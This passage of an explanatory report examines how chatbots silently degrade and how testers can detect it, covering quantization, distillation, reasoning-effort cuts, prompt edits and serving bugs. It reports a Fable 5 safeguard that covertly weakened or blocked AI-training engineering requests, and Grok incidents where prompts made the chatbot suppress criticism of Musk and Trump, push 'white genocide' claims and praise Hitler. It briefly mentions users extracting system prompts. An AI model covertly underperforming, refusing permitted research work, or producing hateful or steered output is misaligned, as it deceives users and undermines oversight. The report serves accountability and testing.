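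An outsider would have had great difficulty detecting this safeguard. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 100 requests has a 97% chance of containing no affected ones, and routine monitoring or diffing on everyday prompts would almost certainly miss it. A targeted test would have needed pairs of equally hard engineering problems, one from AI training and one from another field, such as weather simulation. Even a clear gap might only have meant that Fable 5 was worse at AI engineering, and because the safeguard was there from the first day, there was no earlier Fable 5 without it for comparison. People also confuse the mechanisms easily. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described quiet rerouting to a lesser model, which the original system card had specifically ruled out.

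Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11 and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, though Willison would have liked it to drop that too. Flagged requests in its apps now go to the latest Opus model, and the user sees a notice. On the API, Fable 5 blocks flagged requests by default and returns a refusal category, but developers can choose an automatic fallback instead.

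Testers can count visible fallbacks, which makes test scores easier to interpret. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. With a few hundred attempts per model, chance could explain a gap of that size. But testers can still separate the attempts that Opus 4.8 finished from the rest, which would have been impossible if Fable 5 had silently given weaker answers instead.

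## Changes made to cut cost

Users who think a model has gotten worse often suspect that the provider is saving money. There are several ways to serve a named model more cheaply, and all of them can leave the name and the price unchanged. Apart from the work of reading the prompt, the cost of an answer is roughly

$$\text{cost}\approx\text{tokens written}\times\text{cost per token}$$

Providers can lower the cost per token by quantizing a model or serving a smaller one, and use fewer tokens by lowering reasoning effort or shortening answers. They can also route some requests to a cheaper model and send the rest to the named model.

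### Lower precision

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The chips have to read the parameters from memory to generate each token, so a provider that shrinks them needs fewer chips or gets more tokens per second from the same ones. Going from 16 bits to 4 usually cuts the cost by less than a factor of four, because the chips also have to store and read a record of each user's conversation.

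Quantization rounds a model's weights. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.006 apart and the error is tiny, which is why 4-bit copies are much easier to detect than 8-bit ones.

A fault in llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, shows how imprecise arithmetic can change a current model's output. On the Tesla P100, an old data-center chip, the program used a fast 16-bit shortcut. Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post that compared Qwen3.6-27B's results with a 32-bit reference. The most probable token matched 96.5% of the time before a three-line fix and 99.9% after it. If mismatches were independent, about 97% of 100-token answers at temperature zero would have contained at least one before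 the fix, and about 10% after it.

Many of those mismatches were probably harmless swaps between words the model rated almost equally likely, so they are weak evidence of lost quality. The repaired program generated text about 1.4% faster, so the shortcut hadn't saved any computing time. An outsider who detected the imprecision on a hosted endpoint could easily have mistaken the bug for a deliberate attempt to cut costs.

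Quantization should do the most damage to long calculations and programs, where one wrong token can spoil everything after it, and the least to everyday questions. KBF found only a small increase in errors on obscure facts. Even 4-bit copies can be good enough for real work. Latent Space mentions a developer who moved a working pipeline from Claude to 4-bit copies of two open-weight models and got denser reports for pennies, though more slowly.

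Outsiders can best test an open-weight model by comparing it with a reference copy, ideally using a shared random seed, since tests on text alone often miss 8-bit copies. For a closed model, they can only compare new answers with old ones.

### Can a model tell that it is quantized?

Users sometimes ask a model directly whether it has changed. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata tested whether this works in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (October 2026). (Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients don't recognize their own impairment.) They made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using several methods, and asked each copy whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its weights had. They used 240 versions of the questions, with the answer options in different orders.

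The 8-bit copies answered much like the 16-bit originals, and both were often wrong about whether they were quantized. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Results for 4-bit copies also varied widely with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues think the shifts come from the damage quantization does to a model, not from the model's awareness of that damage. Showing the models their own earlier answers didn't help them tell whether they were quantized.

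The researchers then looked for a trace of quantization that the models might not be using. They fed answers from all three versions to the unquantized model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to tell which version had written each answer. The classifier was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For Gemma 3 27B, it recognized 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones.

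The trace inside the quantized models was far stronger. When the classifier could read a model's internal activity as the model processed a prompt, accuracy rose to nearly 100% right after the first quantized layer. The models themselves can't report the information the classifier found there.

Training helped only in limited ways. Izawa and colleagues trained the unquantized models to judge answers in three formats.

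| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the precision behind one answer | 33% | about 38% |
| Pick which of two answers came from a given precision | 50% | about 61% |
| Pick which of three answers came from a given precision | 33% | about 60% |

These figures are for Qwen3-32B. Most of the success came from spotting 4-bit answers next to higher-precision ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained one small add-on for the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions together, and the models learned to state their own precision with 100% accuracy. But this worked only for the quantization method used in training. 8-bit copies made by other methods all answered "16-bit".

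A model's statement that it is or isn't quantized is therefore worthless as evidence. The classifier labeled one answer at a time, but testers can get a stronger signal by combining many answers. Suppose it labels 47.6% of a 4-bit copy's answers "4-bit", and 30% of the original's. By the formula used earlier for test scores, about 120 answers from each would be enough to tell them apart. The 30% is an assumption, and testers would need the model's weights to build such a classifier.

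### Smaller and distilled replacements

OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of what a provider could save by serving a smaller model. Terra and Luna are cheaper models in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), Terra matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, and Luna costs 80% less than Sol. If prices roughly follow costs, a provider that secretly served Luna under Sol's name would save about 80% on each token.

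On some tasks, hardly anyone would notice if Luna replaced Sol. Latent Space reported at the launch that the company LlamaIndex had tested the models on extracting text, tables and charts from documents, and found Luna about six times cheaper than Sol with only minor losses in quality. The GPT-5.6 models still struggled with charts and complex layouts, so a tester trying to detect a swap would need tasks that Sol does well and Luna doesn't.

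Distillation makes such tasks harder to find because the developer trains the small model to imitate the large one. A common way is to minimize the average gap between their predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_t P_{\text{large}}(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{large}}(t\mid x)}{P_{\text{small}}(t\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text drawn from the training collection $D$, and $t$ is a possible next token. Since this is an average over $D$, common requests dominate it. If a question about a minor 19th-century canal appears once in ten million texts, getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the average. A small model can store fewer facts, so it learns common tasks, such as writing a good email, at the expense of rare facts like those about the canal.

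Suppose the imitation matches the original on 98% of requests, where both are right 80% of the time. On the other 2%, which need rare knowledge or difficult reasoning, the original is still right 80% of the time but the imitation only 40%. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. An auditor who sampled ordinary requests would need about 40,000 questions on each test date to detect this drop, but about 20 would be enough if all of them came from the other 2%.

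Detecting a change is much easier than showing that the new model is smaller. A distilled model has different weights, so logprob tracking or border inputs would probably reveal the switch within a day, but they would also flag ordinary retraining. To argue that the new model is smaller, an outsider needs a pattern that retraining wouldn't easily produce, and a loss of obscure facts is the best candidate. A tester can save a few hundred obscure questions that the model answers correctly, then ask them again with web search turned off after a suspected change.

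Even a clear drop in factual accuracy wouldn't prove distillation, because some prompts can also cause a model to make more factual errors, as they did with Kimi K2, and a new filter might block some of the questions. Speed is weak evidence because better software also makes models faster. The tests that identify models are least reliable on closely related models, and a distilled copy is about as closely related to the original as a model can be. An outsider probably couldn't prove that a closed model was distilled without a document or an admission from the company.

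### Less reasoning, cheaper routes and shorter answers

Reasoning effort can change the cost of an answer more than any other setting. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counts three GPT-5.6 models and six effort levels, from Light to Ultra. He loosely compares choosing a model to choosing a training budget, and choosing an effort level to choosing how much computing goes into each answer. The Chinese news story *Codex大改版口碑塌房，GPT-5.6成了Token刺客* (爱范儿, 2026) quotes Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team as saying that one task can take 5 to 10 times as many tokens at Ultra as at Medium. When Willison asked for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at every setting, the cost ranged from 0.71 cents for Luna with no reasoning to 48.55 cents for Sol at max.

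How much users lose from lower effort depends on the task. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave a mid-tier model a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten math problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, but high effort took roughly 50% longer than low effort on the code and 33% longer on the math. Saxton adds that published benchmarks show gains from higher effort on long, hard coding and agent work, with diminishing returns at the highest levels. He also cites Anthropic's warning that too much effort "can degrade answer quality", so lowering effort could improve some answers.

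An easy benchmark may therefore miss a cut in effort. The reasoning token count is the best measure, since many APIs report it even when they hide the reasoning. In a chat app, a tester can measure how long the app takes to answer a fixed set of hard problems, repeating the test at several times of day to average out the effects of traffic.

A large drop on a hard benchmark isn't good evidence that a provider has switched to a smaller model, because settings alone can cause one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games with two API settings turned on. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarized old material when the conversation grew too long. If a provider turned such settings off in its app, users would see the product get much worse even though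 the weights hadn't changed.

Routing easy requests to a cheaper model saves money in proportion to how many requests the provider diverts. If 60% of requests go to a model that costs a fifth as much, the total cost falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52% of the original. Quality should drop mostly on requests that look easy but aren't, such as a short question with a hidden catch. A tester can send prompts that range from trivial to hard, run an identity test on each group separately, and check whether the easy group seems to come from a different model. This is difficult for a closed model if the cheaper one belongs to the same family.

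In companies' engineering posts, "routing" usually means choosing where a model runs, which needn't affect which model is used. OpenAI, for example, says it routes requests by geography, available capacity and type of chip.

Shorter answers save money because the model writes fewer tokens. A provider can ask for brevity in the system prompt, cap the length, or train for it. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, so that it takes a more direct path through a task. Anyone can measure the change in length by sending the same prompts again. It is harder to judge whether the shorter answers leave out anything useful, since some users want the explanation and others need only the result. Shortened repair instructions, for example, may omit a necessary step.

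### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

The days after GPT-5.6 Sol came out on July 9 show how several of these changes can be confused with one another. The first complaints were about cost. Gizchina's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5.6 Sol Wants to Fix AI’s Biggest Cost Problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had called Sol 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding. But subscribers found that it used up their allowances very quickly. A blogger quoted by 爱范儿 said they had never hit the limit so fast, even on the expensive Pro plan.

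In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, a developer named Schmalbach later compared two 14-day periods of his own logs at xhigh, the API's second-highest reasoning setting for Sol. Sol used 16.45 million tokens per session, compared with 7.30 million for GPT-5.5. This explains why people were annoyed, but the sessions involved different work, so it doesn't disprove Altman's figure, which was about efficiency on particular tasks.

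Some users also reported that Sol's "juice" had gone down within days of the release. Juice is a nickname for an internal value that controls how much the model reasons, and people usually try to get the model to reveal it. This is somewhat better evidence than asking a model whether it is quantized, because a model can repeat a number in its instructions, but it can also make one up. Comparing reasoning-token counts on the same hard problems before and after the supposed drop would have been far more convincing.

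In this case, OpenAI confirmed that it had been changing the reasoning effort. Sottiaux explained several fixes in a public thread, which Latent Space summarized in its issue for July 11 to 13. OpenAI reversed some experimental changes to juice, made the model cheaper to run, which would give subscribers roughly 10% more usage, and stopped Sol from starting too many helper agents at the high settings. It also reduced the context limit, the amount of text the model can consider at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 after the larger limit had side effects on billing and usage.

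Latent Space doesn't report the experiment's values, how many users were in it, or what OpenAI was trying to learn. Its summary supports the claim that effort changed temporarily while the name stayed the same, but not that OpenAI lowered the effort to save money.

The evidence for that claim is circumstantial and mixed. OpenAI said that traffic had reached about twice its earlier peak, so it had good reason to save chips. But in the same few days it reset users' allowances several times and suspended the five-hour usage limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers, which a company that only wanted to spend less wouldn't have done. IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these measures and doesn't mention juice. Lower effort would also have made allowances last longer, which subscribers were asking for, so the experiment could have been a response to complaints,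 a way of saving chips, or both.

The cut to the context window was easier to verify because Codex displays the limit. *The Context Window Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the cut to July 13 and says users got no advance notice. The usable window, which excludes a 5% safety margin, shrank by 26.9%, from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. When a session fills the window, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary, so it loses details sooner with a smaller window.

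*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), a report by Sottiaux and OpenAI's Codex team, had already found that performance declined as the number of these summaries in a session increased. A developer who noticed Sol forgetting things in a long session in mid-July might have blamed the juice when the cause was the smaller window. Comparing long sessions with short ones, where the window would have made no difference, would have helped to separate the two causes.

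### The argument from incentive

Many accusations, including those about Sol, rest on an argument that is weaker at each step than it looks. The argument is that a provider gains by making the model worse, can do so without being caught, and therefore did.

Whether a provider gains from generating fewer tokens depends on how customers pay. A subscriber pays the same each month however much the model writes, so OpenAI saves money on every token it doesn't generate. An API customer pays by the token, so a model that reasons less brings in less revenue. Zhang and colleagues made this point about resellers, but it also applies to model developers. Quantization is more tempting on the API, since the provider charges the same for a token that costs less to produce.

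A weaker model can also cost more overall. According to Latent Space, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Fable 5 could cost less per task than Opus 4.8 because it delegated better and wasted less work. If a cheaper model fails and the user asks three more times, a provider with subscription customers may spend more.

Providers can also cut costs substantially without making answers worse. OpenAI says rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips, and related work reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%. Better speculative decoding made token generation more than 15% more efficient. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

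The standard version of this method doesn't change the large model's output distribution. Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 73% to "yes" and 27% to "no", while the draft model assigns 60% and 40%. The software keeps every "yes" from the draft model. It keeps each "no" with probability 27/40 and changes the rest to "yes". That gives 60% + 13% = 73% "yes" and 27% "no", which matches the large model's probabilities.

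Such gains weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a company can both improve its software and quantize its model. They also make two common pieces of evidence less persuasive. Faster answers may come from better software rather than a smaller model. A sensitive test may detect a change only because a new kernel adds numbers in a different order, even though the answers are just as good.

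A provider risks its reputation by cutting quality drastically, but much less by making small cuts that few people would notice. Sol arrived days after Anthropic had relaunched Claude Fable 5, and Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) predicted that the release would intensify competition between the leading developers. Codex gained about a million users in roughly a day. Making the flagship model obviously worse then would have been foolish, because many of those users could have switched to Claude just as quickly. But almost no one would notice a one-point loss on hard tasks, and the savings across millions of users could still be large.

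Providers have also denied making such changes. Ted Sanders of OpenAI ruled out quantization when the price of o3 fell, and Anthropic wrote in its September 2025 postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. These denials deserve some weight because they are specific enough for an employee or a leaked document to disprove. But Sanders's statement covered only one model on the API, and neither denial rules out a lower default reasoning effort chosen for some other reason. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced some complaints to such a change in products built on Claude, though not in the API.

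When OpenAI investigated an earlier wave of complaints about Codex in October 2025, it found no single large cause. It tested each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. It also found that sessions were using more summaries and that a bug occasionally made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI was investigating itself, so skepticism is fair, but the findings are unflattering and fit what users had described. Keeping the older machines in service had presumably saved money, and their slightly worse performance seems to have been unintended.

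A bigger weakness of the argument is that providers always want to save money, so this motive can't explain why a model got worse on a particular day. A more useful version of the theory is that providers cut quality when they run short of chips. If so, answers should be worse at busy hours and better at night, or get worse after a surge in users until new capacity arrives. Anyone can check for the daily pattern by running the same hard tasks at noon and at 3 a.m. for several weeks and recording the reasoning tokens. Finding that pattern would be evidence about motive, though a fault that occurs only on overloaded machines could also produce it.

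### Developers and hosts

Companies that host other people's open-weight models have different incentives. OpenAI's reputation depends on how good Sol is, but a host sells the same Llama or Kimi as a dozen competitors and competes mostly on price and speed. A customer who gets poor answers may well blame the model instead of the host. Latent Space quotes a Reddit comment on usage at OpenRouter: "It's hard to compare benchmarks, but easy to compare bills." If customers can see prices but not precision, a host that quantizes its copy can win business from one that doesn't by charging less.

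Quantization is also easy for hosts. Anyone can quickly download or make a 4-bit copy of an open-weight model, whereas distillation takes training data, chips and skill. A customer who suspects a host of changing a model should therefore first consider quantization, a shorter context limit or a smaller model from the same family. With a closed model, lower reasoning effort and changes to the app are at least as likely.

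The evidence is consistent with this difference but doesn't prove that cost was the motive. Nearly all the changes that logprob tracking detected in 2025 were on open-weight models, and about a third of the Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested didn't match Meta's weights. Some of those cases surely involved cost cutting. Others could have been bugs like the one in llama.cpp, or software differences that didn't save any money.

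Cost-cutting changes by hosts are also easier to detect, because a customer can rent a machine for an afternoon, run the published weights at full precision and compare the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with Sol. If the host's answers match those from a 4-bit copy and differ from the original's, quantization is a strong explanation, and the customer can ask the host which precision it uses or switch to a host that states it.

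## Changed prompts, changed product settings and serving faults

A single edit to a chatbot's instructions, or a bug in the software that runs it, can make it rude, forgetful or political overnight, even if the provider hasn't retrained it or tried to save money.

Instructions have this much influence because a model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it. The probability of an answer $y$ is

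$$P_\theta(y\mid s,x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt and $x$ for the user's message. Editing $s$ can change the distribution of answers as much as retraining $\theta$ can. Suppose a model opens its replies to provocative posts with an insult 10% of the time, and a new line about being blunt raises the logit of that opening by 2. The odds go from 1:9 to about 0.82:1, so the model now does it 45% of the time. The line also affects every later token. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek (2025) that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how chatbots respond.

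An API request uses the developer's system prompt $s$, or none, instead of the app's, so a tester who monitors only the API will find no change when the provider edits the app's prompt.

### Testing which prompt is in use

The easiest way to learn a system prompt is to ask the model for it, but the answer can mislead. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's chatbot, refused to show its prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison first treated this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display bug. He later added that some of the text users had extracted might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

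Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, offer a statistical test for companies that suspect a rival of copying their prompt. The tester sends the same questions to the suspect app and to a model running the known prompt, three times each. A program called a sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. For question $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the average vector under the known prompt, $\mu_k^*$ the suspect's average, and $\mu_k^u$ the average under an unrelated prompt from the same field. The test measures the gap

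$$\delta_k=\cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^*)-\cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^u)$$

The second term is needed because any two answers to the same question are somewhat alike. In one test on Claude Haiku 4.5, the two similarities averaged 0.937 and 0.846, a gap of 0.091.

Across four inexpensive models and eight question sets, the test averaged an AUC of 0.876 when the copied prompt ran on the same model and 0.725 when it ran on a different one. The questions matter a great deal, since the choice of prompt explained 42.9% of the variation in similarity on math word problems, where answers include their reasoning, but only 1.7% on general exam questions.

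The rule for declaring a match should be stricter. It uses 25 questions and declares a match if more than half the gaps are positive. A copy gives a positive gap on 78.6% of questions, so if the questions are independent, the rule will detect it more than 99.9% of the time. But for an app that isn't a copy, the gaps should average about zero. If each gap has an even chance of being positive, the rule will wrongly declare a match half the time. Requiring at least 18 positive gaps would reduce the false match rate to about 2% and still detect about 85% of copies.

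This test is better at spotting a different prompt than a small edit. The unrelated prompts in the study described different tasks, whereas a provider usually changes a few lines. The test is also designed to tolerate rewording, and even complete rewrites of a prompt scored at least 0.889 on Claude. When the researchers put one sentence asking for a formal academic tone in front of a copied prompt, though, the AUC on a task with short answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing.

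A tester who doesn't have an app's prompt can still look for changes to it by comparing the app's new answers with its old ones. Dima and colleagues do this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They report that the test also detects subtle instructions slipped into a prompt.

Published prompts allow a more direct experiment. According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that made theirs public in May 2025. If a provider publishes an edit, a tester can send the same questions through the API with the old and new prompts and check whether the answers differ in the same way as the app's did. A match shows that the edit is enough to produce the new behavior. If the app's answers resemble those from neither prompt, the published text may be incomplete, or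 another layer may have changed.

### Five incidents

Companies later explained what had gone wrong in each of the following cases.

| Product and date | Share affected | What users saw | Popular explanation | Company's stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, February 2025 | Not disclosed | An instruction to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Musk was censoring his critics | An employee edited the prompt without asking |
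| Grok, May 2025 | Not disclosed | Remarks about "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions | Musk or his lieutenants were pushing their politics | An "unauthorized modification" of the prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not disclosed | Antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler | xAI was trying to make Grok less "woke" | A code update brought back old instructions |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once | Worse answers, stray foreign characters, broken code | Anthropic was saving money | Three infrastructure bugs |
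| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Not disclosed | Weaker coding, forgetfulness, usage limits that ran out early | Anthropic had weakened its models | Lower default effort, a bug and an instruction to be brief |

### Grok's three prompt incidents

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers posts on his social network, X. In February 2025, about a week after the release of Grok 3, users asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show its instructions. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok's reply included an instruction to "ignore all sources" saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The instruction hadn't fully worked, because Grok still called Musk "a notable contender".

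xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports, he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He argued that the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompt. When Jones's team at Euronews tested Grok again, it named Musk without hedging, which supports the claim that xAI had removed the line. Euronews also asked xAI to corroborate Babuschkin's account of the employee, but had received no reply when it published.

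The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed genocide of white South Africans. xAI said whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

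xAI didn't name the person responsible or publish the altered instruction. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that it also didn't explain how an unauthorized person had gained such access. The missing text matters because xAI blamed an unauthorized modification for Grok's Holocaust denial that month too. An instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously make a chatbot doubt the Holocaust, and without the wording outsiders can't check whether it did.

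In July, the published prompts may have led outsiders to the wrong explanation. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added public instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. In *14 posts tagged "grok"*, Willison guessed that the new public lines had caused the problem.

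xAI gave a different explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds the bot had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said it had run ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and had traced the behavior to three lines. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published.

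The timing fits xAI's account. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 3 p.m., or 6 p.m. Eastern. According to Czopek, that is about when Grok's account called its posts an "unacceptable error". An instruction to match the tone of a post would also explain why Grok echoed extremists. However, xAI removed the public line and disabled the bot on the same day, so Grok's recovery doesn't show which instructions were responsible. The ablations could show this, but xAI's statement gave only the conclusion drawn from them.

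The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt, because a small change to the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. His objection is compatible with xAI's explanation, since the old instructions could have triggered the behavior in a model that xAI's training had left unusually easy to influence. Testers could check this by giving the same three lines and the same posts to several companies' models through their APIs.

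A monitor would have needed different questions to catch each incident. The February instruction concerned one narrow subject, while the May edit was obvious even in answers about baseball. In July, Grok's replies depended partly on the tone of the post it was answering, so a monitor that sent only polite, neutral questions might have missed the problem.

xAI had promised in May to review every prompt edit, but the July instructions arrived through a code update. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional task force asked which safety tests xAI ran before updating Grok and whether it had followed a different process in May. Willison recommended that xAI publish its prompts automatically whenever it deploys them, since its manual process had evidently failed.

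A related problem arose in July because web search results had changed, not because xAI had changed anything. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. xAI fixed the problem by editing the prompt, and this time it posted the new lines on GitHub.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

Claude's decline in August 2025 was less obvious than Grok's outbursts, because many users had only an occasional bad session and others had no trouble. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on September 17, 2025, explains why the effects were so uneven.

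Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and also sells it through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On August 5, it began mistakenly sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the error far more common. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on August 31.

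The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests probably went there too. If the router had chosen a server independently each time, a person who sent 20 requests when misrouting was at its peak would have had a 97% chance of at least one misrouted request. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message over the whole period. That share was lower partly because the peak was brief, but stickiness would also have concentrated the errors on fewer people, so one programmer could get repeated bad responses while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing.

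The second bug began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug was in the step that chooses the next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it could drop the most probable one. If three tokens have probabilities of 73%, 20% and 7%, dropping the first raises the other two to 74% and 26%. The model then always chooses one of those two, when it should do so only 27%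 of the time.

Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this bug in December 2024, when it added a workaround for tokens that went missing at temperature zero. Some parts of the software calculated with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

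Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought the bug had probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It couldn't reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints contradicted one another and no single cause could explain them all. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes and didn't immediately suspect the load balancer. Its privacy rules protected users but also made the faults harder to reproduce, because they limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported.

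Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. They probably also missed it because most requests were routed correctly. If a misrouted request had a 70% chance of success instead of 80%, and 16% of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by only 1.6 points. Detecting that drop would take about 10,000 questions on each date. At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, detecting the drop would take about four million. Tests that bypassed the faulty load balancer would have found no drop, however many questions they included. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

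The corruption bug didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. An outside tester who sent the same prompts to Anthropic and Vertex AI throughout August would therefore have had good reason to suspect the serving system rather than the weights. Counting Thai and Chinese characters in English answers would also have helped detect the corruption bug. Anthropic later added a similar check to its deployment process.

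### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The following spring, users complained about Claude Code for another six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

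On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks but much shorter waits, and it made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the product, so this change wasn't silent. Users still complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic changed it back to high on April 7.

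The second change, on March 26, was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also kept Anthropic's servers from reusing stored work from earlier requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

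The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

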